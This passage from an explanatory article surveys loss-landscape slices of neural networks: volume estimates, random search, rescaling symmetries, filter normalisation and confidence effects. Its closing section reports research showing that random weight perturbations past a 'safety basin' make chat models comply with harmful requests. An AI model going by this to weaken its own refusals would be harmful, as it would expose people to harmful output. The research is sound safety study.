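If the region were an exact ellipsoid and P were proportional to H^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian, every sample would give the correct volume. For large networks, Scherlis and Belrose build P from the running averages of each weight's squared gradient, which the Adam optimiser already stores. These averages are a rough measure of how sharp the loss is along each weight.

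Competing choices of P can be judged by comparing the sizes of the estimates they give. The estimator is correct on average and never negative, so the chance that it exceeds the true volume by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. When estimates differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, the larger one is therefore almost certainly closer to the truth. On a network of 4,810 parameters for recognising handwritten digits, using the full Hessian gave almost the same results as no correction, while using only its diagonal did much better. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and tentatively suggest that the directions that are flattest at the centre may not be quite the ones along which the region extends farthest.

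Some radii are infinite. For example, a few pixels were never used in the digit images, so the weights attached to them could change by any amount without affecting the outputs. The ordinary volume is then infinite too. *Hessian and Basin volume* notes that, as a result, the median estimate keeps rising as the number of samples grows. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by weighting each point by its probability under the distribution used to initialise the network. The weighted volume is the chance that a random initialisation lands in the region. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate this chance at one in 10^360,000,000, or roughly twelve zeros per parameter.

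They also tested whether the estimate could tell two image networks apart. One was trained normally, and the other was trained with an added loss term that pushed it to do badly on a separate "poison" set of images. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume, with or without the correction. However, the uncorrected estimate for the ordinary network came almost entirely from one unusually long radius, so the uncorrected comparison was partly luck. They can't say how far off the corrected estimates are, because the true volumes aren't known.

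The cutoff experiments are more directly useful for plotting slices. For Pythia, the estimated volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, so the radii grew as the square root of the cutoff. A parabola behaves this way, which means the KL divergence along these directions was close to quadratic over a wide range.

### Other minima

In high dimensions, a random slice will almost never run into a second, better minimum. Two random lines in three-dimensional space miss each other, but a random line and a plane nearly always meet. More generally, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* that in n dimensions, a random flat space of dimension d meets a flat solution set of dimension s with probability 1 if d + s is at least n, and with probability 0 otherwise.

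A line has d = 1, so it meets the solution set only if that set has dimension n − 1 or more. This holds in a toy problem from Araya and colleagues, where the weights of a linear model must add up to 1. That is one equation, and for almost any direction, adjusting one number, the position along the line, solves it. A network that must match 1,000 target values exactly has to satisfy 1,000 equations, so a line would normally miss its solutions.

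Training only has to reach a low loss, and the set of low-loss points has some thickness, so a random line has a nonzero chance of hitting it. That chance is too small to be useful. For example, if a network has a million parameters and a ball of good solutions with radius 10 is centred at a distance of 20 from it, a random line through the network hits the ball with a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

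Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, measured how many random directions are needed to reach a target loss. They trained small image networks by adjusting only d numbers, each of which moved all the weights along one fixed random direction. As d increased, the chance of reaching the target jumped from near 0 to near 1 at a threshold that was a small fraction of the number of parameters. A lower target loss raised the threshold. Starting the restricted training after a few steps of training all the weights lowered the threshold for the more demanding targets.

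Larsen and colleagues explain this by how large the low-loss set looks from the starting point, meaning how many of the directions from there lead to it. They express this apparent size as a dimension and show that a random d-dimensional subspace is likely to miss the set if d plus that dimension is less than n, the number of parameters. A random line would have a good chance of hitting the set only if nearly every direction led to it. Well-chosen directions work much better than random ones. When Larsen and colleagues used the principal components of an earlier training path, 20 to 60 directions were enough to match full training.

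Random slices that all show one valley are therefore no evidence against better minima nearby, because the slices would look the same even if there were thousands of them.

### Random search

Random changes to a trained language model's weights can improve it. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise of 0.001 per weight to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often a model's score on a task rose. The share of improvements grew steadily with model size. The smallest models were at a local peak of accuracy, while the larger ones had many better settings nearby. Most of these settings did better on one task and worse on others. Gan and Isola then made thousands of noisy copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a task and had them vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat standard training methods that used the same amount of training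 computation, but producing an answer took 50 times as much computation.

This doesn't conflict with the result on lines, because a random move can lower the loss by going slightly downhill, without reaching another minimum. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) calculates how much the best of N random moves lowers the loss. Where the loss is nearly linear, a move δ changes it by about g·δ, where g is the gradient. If δ has independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ, then g·δ has standard deviation σ|g|, whatever the number of parameters n. The slope along a random unit direction shrinks as 1/√n, but the length of the move grows as √n, so the two effects cancel.

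The best of N moves lowers the loss by about

σ|g|√(2 ln N)

for large N. This grows very slowly: a million draws give only 1.5 times the gain of a thousand. On average, choosing the best draw for one task has no first-order effect on a second task whose gradient is perpendicular to g.

The theorem applies only while curvature is negligible, and the previous section's formulas show roughly when it stops being so. Curvature adds about ½σ²tr(H) to the loss after a Gaussian move, and this increase is nearly the same for every draw if random slices have similar curvatures. With the increase included, the best choice of σ gives a net decrease in loss of |g|² ln N/tr(H). Once curvature matters, the decrease can therefore depend on the number of parameters n, because the trace is a sum of n eigenvalues.

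Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured the linear range by comparing the loss at opposite points on random slices through Qwen2.5-0.5B. Half the difference between f(α) and f(−α) gives the linear part, which was larger than the curvature part at noise of about 0.0001 per weight. At higher noise, the curvature part was larger and random moves made the model worse. This fits with Gan and Isola's results for the same small model, since they used ten times as much noise, but it doesn't explain why larger models tolerate that noise so well.

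At 0.0001, a vote among the best random moves gained about 10 percentage points on held-out questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It gained nothing on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Undirected search can be very inefficient. In a small transformer that had forgotten how to sort digits, the best random move in the full space raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, while the best move of the same length within the space of the first ten or so retraining steps raised it by 9 points.

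Gan and Isola measure task accuracy, and they attribute part of the gain from their voting method to better formatting of answers. A random change to the weights can raise accuracy without lowering the cross-entropy, so their results don't directly describe loss slices.

### Noise from the evaluation examples

Selecting the best of many random moves also selects for luck. Suppose that no move has any real benefit, but each changes whether a model answers correctly on 10% of 200 test questions, with gains and losses equally likely. The measured change in accuracy then has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and the best of 1,000 moves will appear to gain about 7 points. With 5,000 questions, the same selection produces a false gain of about 1.4 points.

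*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind for random search on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On average, only a fifth of the 20 moves the search selected still helped on held-out problems. A share of improved directions means little unless it is measured on examples not used in the selection.

Ordinary slices involve less selection, but they still depend on a sample of directions and a sample of examples. Adding directions reduces only the error from sampling directions. Suppose the loss at some distance rises by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between examples. With 1,000 examples, the standard error of the average rise is 0.0095, nearly half the rise. If the loss rises sharply on the same examples along every direction, all the curves share this error, and a hundred of them can form a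 narrow band around the wrong value.

The binomial bound has the same limitation, because 44 successes measured on one set of examples support a claim about directions for that set only. Repeating the measurement on a second set is a simple check, and it is often more useful than testing another hundred directions.

### Grids in several dimensions

Varying several directions at once covers more of the region. *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that computes the loss on a grid spanned by two to five eigenvectors of the Hessian, usually those with the largest eigenvalues. The number of loss evaluations rises steeply with each added direction. A grid with 11 points per direction needs 121 evaluations in two dimensions and 161,051 in five.

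A five-dimensional grid can't be drawn, so the package summarises it as a merge tree. If water slowly filled the landscape, separate pools would form at the minima and join when the water reached the lowest pass between them. The tree records the height of each minimum and of the pass where its pool joins another. The tree can correct a false impression from a single slice, because two valleys separated by a ridge along that line may be connected by a low path around it.

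The package also reduces the tree to one number, the saddle–minimum average distance (SMAD), which is the average depth of the pools, weighted by each pool's share of the grid. A low value means a smooth landscape. In the MultiBERT language models, SMAD fell sharply between steps 20,000 and 40,000 of one training run while the trace of the Hessian rose, so the two measures capture different things. In a comparison of two networks that predict molecular properties, differences in trace correlated with differences in accuracy across ten properties, while SMAD showed no significant correlation.

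Five directions are still a tiny part of a space with millions, and because the package chooses them for their sharpness, the binomial bound doesn't apply. A merge tree can show that two valleys are connected within its grid. If they look separate there, a path may still connect them along a direction the grid leaves out.

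## Why can the same network look sharp in one plot and flat in another?

How far a network's weights can move before the loss rises depends partly on how large the weights are. In most networks, one layer's weights can be scaled up and the next layer's scaled down to compensate, leaving the network's output unchanged. Two copies of a network that give the same output on every input can therefore have different slices, one sharp and one flat.

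### A network with two weights

Take a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and train it on one example whose input and target are both 1. Half the squared error is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss and give the same output for every input. Multiplying one layer by a number and dividing the next by the same number leaves the output unchanged, which is called a rescaling symmetry. Wherever w₁w₂ = 1, the Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁² and off-diagonal entries of 1, so its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂².

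| | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Average curvature along a random unit direction | 1 | 50 |
| Curvature along w₁ alone | 1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature along w₂ alone | 1 | 100 |
| Step limit for gradient descent, 2/λ | 1 | 0.02 |
| Curvature along directions scaled to each weight | 0 or 4 | 0 or 4 |

The last row uses directions whose entries have the same size as the weights: (1, ±1) at the first point and (10, ±0.1) at the second. If both entries are positive, moving to α = 0.1 makes each weight 10% larger. The loss along the slice is then ½((1 + α)² − 1)² at both points, with a curvature of 4 at α = 0. If the signs differ, the same move makes one weight 10% larger and the other 10% smaller. Their product barely changes, and the loss is ½α⁴, with a curvature of 0 at α = 0. For either choice of signs, the two networks now have identical slices because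 α measures the relative change in each weight.

The steepness at (10, 0.1) doesn't affect the network's predictions, but it does affect training. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would settle at (1, 1) but could not stay at (10, 0.1), where the largest stable learning rate is 0.02. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2025) covers the same effect for products of matrices. It gives an exact formula for the top eigenvalue of the Hessian at every minimum and shows that, for two matrices, the flattest minima have factors with equal largest singular values. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent escaped from a minimum that was too sharp for its step size. A plot without rescaling can therefore be right for studying step size even though it is wrong for comparing what two networks have learned.

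### The general argument

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If a ReLU's input doubles, so does its output. Multiplying a whole layer by any positive number c and dividing the next layer by c therefore keeps the network's predictions the same on both training and test data. This rescaling divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by c², multiplies the second layer's block by c², and does not change the entries that mix the two layers.

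Dinh and colleagues use this to undermine four ways of measuring sharpness at a minimum:

- Top eigenvalue and trace: unless the Hessian is zero, some choice of c raises both above any value one likes.
- Number of sharp directions: if the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has m weights, rescaling can push at least r − m eigenvalues above any chosen value. A measure that ignores a few large eigenvalues is not safe either.
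- Highest loss within a distance ε: choose c so that the first layer's length is ε. Setting that layer to zero is then a move of length ε, and it leaves a network with the same output for every input. The highest loss nearby is at least that of the best constant prediction.
- Volume of the surrounding low-loss region: this is infinite for every minimum with nonzero layers, since the region follows the rescaled copies outwards without end. By this measure all minima are equally flat.

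Rescaling can increase the trace without limit but can't reduce it to zero. If the two layers contribute A and B to the trace, rescaling changes it to A/c² + Bc², which is never below 2√(AB). In the two-weight example, this lower limit is 2, the value at (1, 1). One way to compare two networks fairly would be to rescale each to minimize its trace first.

The paper also considers a complete change of variables. Suppose a model stores a weight w as u, where w = u³. At a minimum of the loss, the curvature along u is (3u²)² times the curvature along w. If two minima, at w = 1 and w = 0.001, have equal curvature along w, their curvatures along u differ by a factor of 10,000. Sharpness is therefore defined only for a given choice of parameters. In practice the architecture usually fixes that choice, so the rescaling argument matters more.

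These results prove that sharpness in raw weights can't determine generalisation by itself. They don't show that training ever produces the lopsided copies, so flatter minima could still tend to generalise better among networks that people train. Dinh and colleagues accept that experiments had found this tendency, and they ask for a more careful definition of flatness. They couldn't extend their argument to the highest loss within a random subspace, one of the measures in the study that had prompted much of the debate. The argument does apply to random slices near their centre, because their average curvature there depends on the trace of the Hessian.

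### The dispute over batch size

That study was *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016). Large batches make it easier to spread training over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that the resulting networks did worse on test data. Keskar and colleagues trained each of six image and speech classifiers twice, with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10% of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Both versions of each classifier averaged above 98% accuracy on the training data, but the large-batch versions were 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points less accurate on test data.

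They then plotted the loss along the line through each pair of solutions from α = −1 to α = 2, with the small-batch network at α = 0 and the large-batch network at α = 1. The valley around the large-batch network was much narrower. To check other directions, they searched for the highest loss in a small box around each solution and divided the rise by one plus the loss at the centre. This score was about 9 to 220 times higher for the large-batch networks. When they restricted the search to random 100-dimensional subspaces, it was still 12 to 84 times higher. The loss rose steeply in only a small part of the space (they give 5% of the dimensions as an example).

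Their explanation was that the noise in small-batch gradients knocks the optimiser out of narrow valleys, while large-batch gradients have too little noise to do so. As a result, large batches became closely associated with sharpness. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) challenged the link to generalisation. Training with a large batch makes fewer weight updates in the same number of passes over the data. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), the 2017 paper attributed the gap in test performance to having too few updates, and closed it by adjusting the number of updates.

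Li and colleagues tested whether these plots reliably show sharpness. They trained VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 8,192, for the same number of passes over the data. Without weight decay, the loss along the line between the two solutions looked flatter around the small-batch solution, as in the earlier study. When they added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, the large-batch solution looked flatter instead.

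| | No weight decay | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Network that looks sharper on the line | large batch | small batch |
| Network with smaller weights | large batch | small batch |
| Network with lower test error | small batch | small batch |

In both columns, the network with smaller weights looks sharper. Batch normalisation rescales the output of each filter (the set of weights that produces one output channel) to a standard size, so the filter's length doesn't affect the network's function. But halving that length makes a given step twice as large relative to the filter and multiplies the slice's curvature by four. Both ends of the line share the same direction and units, so the end with smaller weights looks sharper even if the two networks are equally sensitive to relative changes.

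The weights differ in size because the two batch sizes lead to different numbers of updates. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass takes about 390 updates with the small batch and 6 with the large one. If a filter's length doesn't affect the loss, the gradient is perpendicular to the filter, so a plain gradient step makes the filter longer. More updates therefore mean larger weights when there is no weight decay, but decay also shrinks the weights at every update. With a decay of 0.0005 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, decay alone would reduce the weights to 14% of their size over 100 passes with the small batch, but only to 97% with the large one. When Li and colleagues plotted the weight norm against the number of updates instead of passes, it changed at the same pace for both batch sizes.

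Weight decay can make a raw slice steeper or flatter, depending on which symmetry the network has. In the two-weight network, it penalises w₁² + w₂², which is also the trace of the Hessian, so it favours the flattest minimum.

Weight scale probably also distorted the box search of Keskar and colleagues, which lets a weight x move by up to ε(|x| + 1). With ε = 0.001, a weight of 0.05 can change by about 2% and a weight of 0.005 by about 20%, so the search can perturb a network with smaller weights proportionally more. But in a batch-normalised network, curvature is inversely proportional to the square of weight size, so weights would have to be about ten times smaller to make the curvature a hundred times larger. Weight size may well explain part of their result, but not all of it.

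### Filter normalisation

Li and colleagues propose to give each network a direction in proportion to its own weights. They draw a Gaussian direction d and rescale it one filter at a time:

dᵢⱼ ← (dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) · ‖θᵢⱼ‖.

Here θᵢⱼ is the weights of filter j in layer i, dᵢⱼ is the matching part of d, and ‖·‖ is length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. In a fully connected layer, a filter is the set of weights leading into one neuron. After this rescaling, α = 0.1 moves every filter by 10% of its own length. If d covers all the weights, its total length equals that of θ.

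Filter normalisation exactly cancels the irrelevant scale of the filters in a batch-normalised layer. Multiplying a filter by c also multiplies its part of the direction by c. This scales every point the filter passes through on the slice by c, and batch normalisation then removes that factor. The layer's learned scales and shifts do affect the function, but Li and colleagues hold them fixed in their random-direction plots, so those plots don't measure how sensitive the network is to these parameters.

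They compared three treatments of the same random directions on VGG-9:

- With no normalisation, flatter curves didn't consistently go with lower test error.
- With layer normalisation, each layer's part of the direction has the length of that whole layer, dᵢ ← (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖. (Transformers contain an unrelated operation of the same name.) In one comparison the flatter of two curves belonged to the network with the higher test error.
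- With filter normalisation, the order of the curves agreed with the order of the test errors.

This is weak evidence for filter normalisation, since it rests on whether the measured sharpness matches test error, judged by eye on a few networks. The same plots can't then be independent evidence that sharpness predicts test error, and testing that would take many more models. The symmetry argument is a better reason to scale the directions, and it doesn't depend on how well the networks generalise.

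Filter normalisation removed most of the difference in apparent sharpness between the two batch sizes, though the large-batch minima still looked somewhat sharper. Li and colleagues' plots of ResNet-56 were misleading in the same way. Raising that network's batch size from 128 to 4,096 increased test error by 4.7 to 5.7 percentage points, with either of two optimisers and with or without weight decay. Weight decay greatly changed the apparent sharpness but barely changed this gap in test error. Both experiments fixed the number of passes over the data, so the larger batches also meant fewer updates, and the results don't separate the two effects.

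### Where filter normalisation stops working

Filter normalisation groups weights by the neuron they lead into, but some rescalings change only part of a group. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each hidden neuron in a ReLU network can be rescaled separately, by multiplying its incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c. The incoming weights form one filter, but each outgoing weight belongs to a filter in the next layer that also contains a weight from every other neuron in the hidden layer.

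A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show the problem. If all four weights are 1, an input of 1 gives an output of 2. With 2 as the target and half the squared error as the loss, the average curvature along filter-normalised directions is 4. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the average curvature to 53. The outgoing weight is now only 0.1, but it shares a filter with a weight of 1, so the random direction changes it by amounts comparable to 1. Those changes have a large effect on the output because they multiply a signal that is now ten times as large.

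Rescaling both neurons together, as Dinh and colleagues do, leaves the average at 4. Filter normalisation therefore corrects for the rescaling of whole layers and batch-normalised filters, but not of single neurons without batch normalisation. Even with batch normalisation, the same problem returns if we multiply a channel's learned scale and shift by a positive constant and divide the next layer's weights for that channel by the same constant.

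Scaling the direction weight by weight would keep the average at 4 in all these cases, but a weight of exactly zero would never move, however sensitive the loss is to it.

Another approach is to treat all rescaled copies of a network as a single point and measure flatness in the resulting space, called a quotient space. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, plots a filter-normalised surface for a small digit classifier beside a version with the scale removed. For networks that fit their training data exactly under squared error, he defines flatness as the trace of the Hessian in the quotient space. He proves that if training with batch size B and learning rate η is stable at such a solution, this trace is at most 2B/η. At a fixed learning rate, going from a batch of 128 to one of 8,192 raises the limit 64-fold. Large batches could therefore find sharper solutions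 even after correcting for scale, though a higher limit doesn't mean that they do. The theorem also describes an idealised optimiser that moves in the quotient space, whereas ordinary gradient descent moves in the raw weights.

### Attention layers

Transformers have symmetries that go beyond rescaling. In an attention layer, each head multiplies the token vectors by one matrix, W_Q, to get queries and by another, W_K, to get keys, then scores each pair of tokens by the inner product of a query and a key. Rotating all queries and keys in the same way leaves every score unchanged, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes. More generally, the scores depend on these matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so replacing W_Q by W_Q A⁻¹ and W_K by W_K Aᵀ leaves them unchanged for any invertible matrix A. The head's value and output matrices have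 the same kind of symmetry.

da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, calculate that these two symmetries make half the parameters of an attention layer redundant. That holds for a layer with a single head. With H heads that split the model's width between them, the share is 1/(2H), or about 4% for 12 heads.

Rotations are a particular problem for filter normalisation. Suppose an attention head has two query coordinates with perpendicular filters of lengths 10 and 0.1. Rotating the queries and keys by 45 degrees gives two filters of length 7.07, so filter normalisation applies equally strong noise to both. In the original coordinates, the short filter now receives about 70 times as much noise as it did before the rotation. Unscaled Gaussian directions and layer-normalised ones don't have this problem, because a rotation preserves both the distribution of Gaussian noise and the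 overall length of the layer.

The table shows whether the typical curve along a random direction stays the same under four changes that leave the network's function alone.

| Scaling of the direction | One layer × c, the next ÷ c | One batch-normalised filter × c | One neuron's inputs × c, outputs ÷ c | Queries and keys rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | changes | changes | changes | same |
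| By layer | same | changes | changes | same |
| By filter | same | same | changes | changes |
| By weight | same | same | same | changes |

None of the four methods passes every test. A researcher can check which tests matter for a given model by rescaling or rotating part of a copy, confirming that the copy's outputs haven't changed, and plotting slices of both the original and the copy.

The available symmetries also depend on how a transformer represents word order. Many language models use rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that this reduces the query–key symmetry to one rotation and one rescaling within each pair. For a head with 128 coordinates, the symmetry's dimension falls from 16,384 to 128. The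 value–output symmetry is unchanged because it doesn't depend on position.

Rescaling is still possible in these models. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) lists exact rescalings for query–key pairs, value–output pairs, and SwiGLU blocks, the feed-forward layers of Llama-style models. In a SwiGLU block, you can multiply a hidden neuron's weights in one matrix by c and divide its outgoing weights by c. This is the same single-neuron rescaling that raised the curvature from 4 to 53, so filter-normalised slices of these language models can be distorted in the same way.

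*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested sharpness measures that correct for rescaling, mostly on transformers, and found that they tracked training settings such as the learning rate better than generalisation. Da Silva and colleagues suspected that these measures had missed the symmetries of attention. They replaced straight moves with geodesics, the shortest paths in the quotient space, and searched for the highest loss within a given distance. In the two-weight example, a geodesic multiplies both weights by the same growing factor, so it starts along the scaled direction that had curvature 4 rather than the one that had curvature 0.

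They then ranked models by sharpness and by the gap between training and test performance. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The last column has two values because the researchers tried two definitions of distance.

| Models | Straight moves, scaled by weight | Geodesic moves |
|---|---|---|
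| 50 small linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83, −0.86 |
| 72 image transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71, −0.70 |
| 35 BERT language models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | 0.06 | 0.28, 0.38 |

Correcting for more of the symmetry strengthened the relationship between sharpness and the generalization gap every time, so the older measures had obscured part of it. But the sign of the relationship isn't consistent. The gap was smaller for the sharper image models and for the flatter BERT models, and da Silva and colleagues say this limits the measure as a predictor until someone can explain it.

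One of their follow-up tests is directly relevant to loss slices, which are straight by definition. On the BERT models, with one of the two definitions of distance, how the size of a move was measured mattered much more than the curve of the path. A straight slice with a well-scaled direction may therefore capture most of the benefit. The scaling would have to suit the architecture, though. With this method's query–key correction, some networks with rotary embeddings would count as identical even though they compute different functions.

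## Why do cross-entropy and accuracy curves through the same model differ?

Accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks first, while cross-entropy depends on how much probability the model gives the correct answer. A small change to the weights nearly always alters that probability, but it changes the top answer only where the top two were close. An accuracy curve can therefore stay level and then drop steeply, while the cross-entropy through the same model rises smoothly from the start. This difference comes from the quantity being plotted, so scaling the direction doesn't remove it.

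### How confidence flattens the loss

In a classifier with two classes, the margin z is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other one. The model gives the correct class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the cross-entropy on that example is ln(1 + e^(−z)). Along a slice, the margin changes with α, and by the chain rule the loss has the curvature

p(1 − p)(z′)² − (1 − p)z″,

where z′ and z″ are the first and second derivatives of the margin with respect to α. Both terms contain the factor 1 − p, which approaches zero as the model becomes more certain of the right answer.

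An example with a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.127 and a p(1 − p) of 0.105. Multiplying the last layer by 5 raises the margin to 10, and both values fall to about 0.000045. Every prediction stays the same because all class scores grow by the same factor.

| Margin | Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | p(1 − p) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | right |
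| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.105 | right |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.644 | 0.249 | right |
| −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.744 | 0.249 | wrong |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.105 | wrong |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 10.000 | 0.000045 | wrong |

How much flatter the slice becomes depends on which weights move. If only the last layer moves, by the same distance as before, z′ is unchanged and the curvature falls by a factor of 2,300. If only earlier layers move, each step now changes the margin five times as much, so the first term falls by a factor of 92.

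Filter normalisation also gives a factor of 92 along directions in the last layer, because it makes them five times longer. It corrects for rescaling that leaves the outputs unchanged, but this rescaling changes the probabilities. Two networks that predict the same classes can therefore have very different filter-normalised slices if one is more confident than the other.

### Why longer training can flatten the slice

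If a network classifies every training example correctly, all its margins are positive, so multiplying the last layer by any number above 1 lowers the loss on every example. The training loss therefore has no minimum at finite weights, and the optimiser can keep lowering it by making the network more confident long after accuracy has reached 100%.

A model usually misclassifies some held-out examples, and its loss on those examples grows as it becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose 90% of the examples have a margin of 2 and the other 10% have a margin of −2. The average loss is 0.327, and multiplying the last layer by 5 raises it to 1.00, though accuracy is still 90%. The same change would make a slice on perfectly classified training data lower and flatter.

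Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argues that low-loss networks with large weights should have small Hessians because the loss shrinks faster than the other factors in the Hessian grow. At low loss, cross-entropy falls roughly exponentially as the margins increase, while the other factors grow polynomially with the weights.

A model with three weights illustrates the argument. Its margin is the product of the weights, and its loss is e^(−margin). If all three weights equal w, the trace of the Hessian is 3w⁴e^(−w³), which falls from 1.02 at a margin of 2 to 0.003 at a margin of 10. Below a margin of 4/3, though, larger weights raise the trace, so the argument applies only once the network fits its data fairly well.

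Weight decay keeps the weights small, so it should make a network's minimum sharper. Granziol tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small images in a hundred classes).

| Network and data | Validation accuracy without decay | Validation accuracy with decay | Effect of decay on sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 93.48% | 94.08% | top eigenvalue rose from 12.26 to 15.84 |
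| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 73.12% | 77.36% | Frobenius norm rose 60-fold |
| WideResNet-28×10, CIFAR-100 | more than 5 points lower | more than 5 points higher | top eigenvalue rose almost 30-fold |

The logistic regression is the cleanest case. Its loss surface is convex, so the runs can't have ended in different valleys, and training continued for 1,000 passes over the data to make sure that it had converged. Its Hessian also has a simple trace: the average over the examples of

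(1 − ‖p‖²)‖x‖²,

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and x is the input, with an extra 1 for the bias. The labels don't appear in this formula, and the inputs were the same in every run. When the mean curvature rose from 0.0132 to 0.0171, lower confidence was therefore the whole cause. The accuracy result is weaker, since the two levels of weight decay differed by only four of the 5,000 validation images.

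The image networks are harder to interpret because weight decay also raises their curvature by shrinking batch-normalised filters, as in the batch-size experiments. For the WideResNet, the ratio of top eigenvalues grew from almost 30 to nearly 1,000 when Granziol switched the batch-normalisation layers to evaluation mode. Some of that gap probably comes from filter size, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

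The trace, Frobenius norm and top eigenvalue aren't comparable between networks that differ in confidence. Granziol goes further and concludes that researchers should abandon these measures when they study generalisation, but the narrower conclusion is safer. One remedy, which changes no predictions, is to multiply each network's scores by a single constant before plotting the slices, choosing the constant that minimises that network's cross-entropy on held-out data.

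Multiplying a curvature measure by the size of the weights doesn't solve the problem either. *Relative flatness*, used by Han and colleagues in 2025, applies the trace formula above to the last layer, with that layer's inputs in place of x, and multiplies the result by the squared length of the layer's weights. In the two-class example, the trace falls by a factor of 2,300 and the squared length rises by a factor of 25, so the product still falls by a factor of 92. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) cautions that relative flatness can change substantially with a classifier's confidence while its decisions stay the same.

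### The other end of the curve

Far from the trained weights, accuracy settles near chance, which is 1/K for K equally common classes. Cross-entropy has no upper limit. It equals ln K if the model spreads its probability evenly, but a network this far from its trained weights often puts most of the probability on one class. If it gives a probability of 0.99 to one of ten classes chosen at random and divides the rest equally among the other nine, its accuracy is still 10%, but its cross-entropy is 6.12, compared with 2.30 (ln 10) for an even spread.

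In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, the loss can grow without bound. Once α is large, the weights are almost entirely αd, so the network is effectively random and its scores grow like α^L. Its accuracy no longer changes, but its loss on wrong answers also grows like α^L. High loss at the edges of a wide plot may therefore reflect the network's growing confidence rather than further damage to what it learned.

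For a language model, ln K is a high baseline. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens it is 9.01, but a model that used only token frequencies to make predictions would have a lower loss. A loss of 8 can therefore mean that the model retains nothing useful.

### How a smooth loss can produce steep walls

A right-or-wrong score can stay nearly flat as the weights move and then worsen steeply, even if nothing in the network changes abruptly. Suppose a model has a margin of 2 at every decision, and moving the weights adds independent, normally distributed noise to each margin. Suppose also that a short answer takes one decision, while a long answer takes 200 and is correct only if every decision is right.

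| Standard deviation of the noise in the margin | Average cross-entropy | Short answers right | Long answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.140 | 99.997% | 99% |
| 0.67 | 0.151 | 99.87% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 0.162 | 99.4% | 29% |
| 1 | 0.183 | 97.7% | 1% |

The cross-entropy rises gradually throughout. The score on long answers barely changes at first and then collapses, with nearly all of the drop between noise levels of 0.5 and 1. Someone who saw only the 0.056 rise in cross-entropy might not suspect that the model could no longer finish a long task.

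The position of the cliff depends on the margins. Doubling every margin doubles the noise the model can tolerate at a given success rate. If the margins vary widely between questions, some answers fail early and others late, so the score declines gradually. The shape of an accuracy curve therefore depends on the length of the answers and the size of the margins, as well as on the loss surface.

### Safety basins

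In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) plotted how often chat models comply with harmful requests as their weights move along random directions. They tested LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scaled each direction layer by layer, so that α = 0.1 moves every layer by 10% of its own length. At each point, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted it as having complied if its answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

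All four models stayed about as safe as the original within some distance of the centre, then became unsafe in what looked like a single step. Peng and colleagues called the flat region a "safety basin". Its width and depth varied between models, and it was wider for LLaMA2 with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion. The basin also appeared when they used a second set of requests and when they used a separate language model instead of the phrase list to judge the answers.

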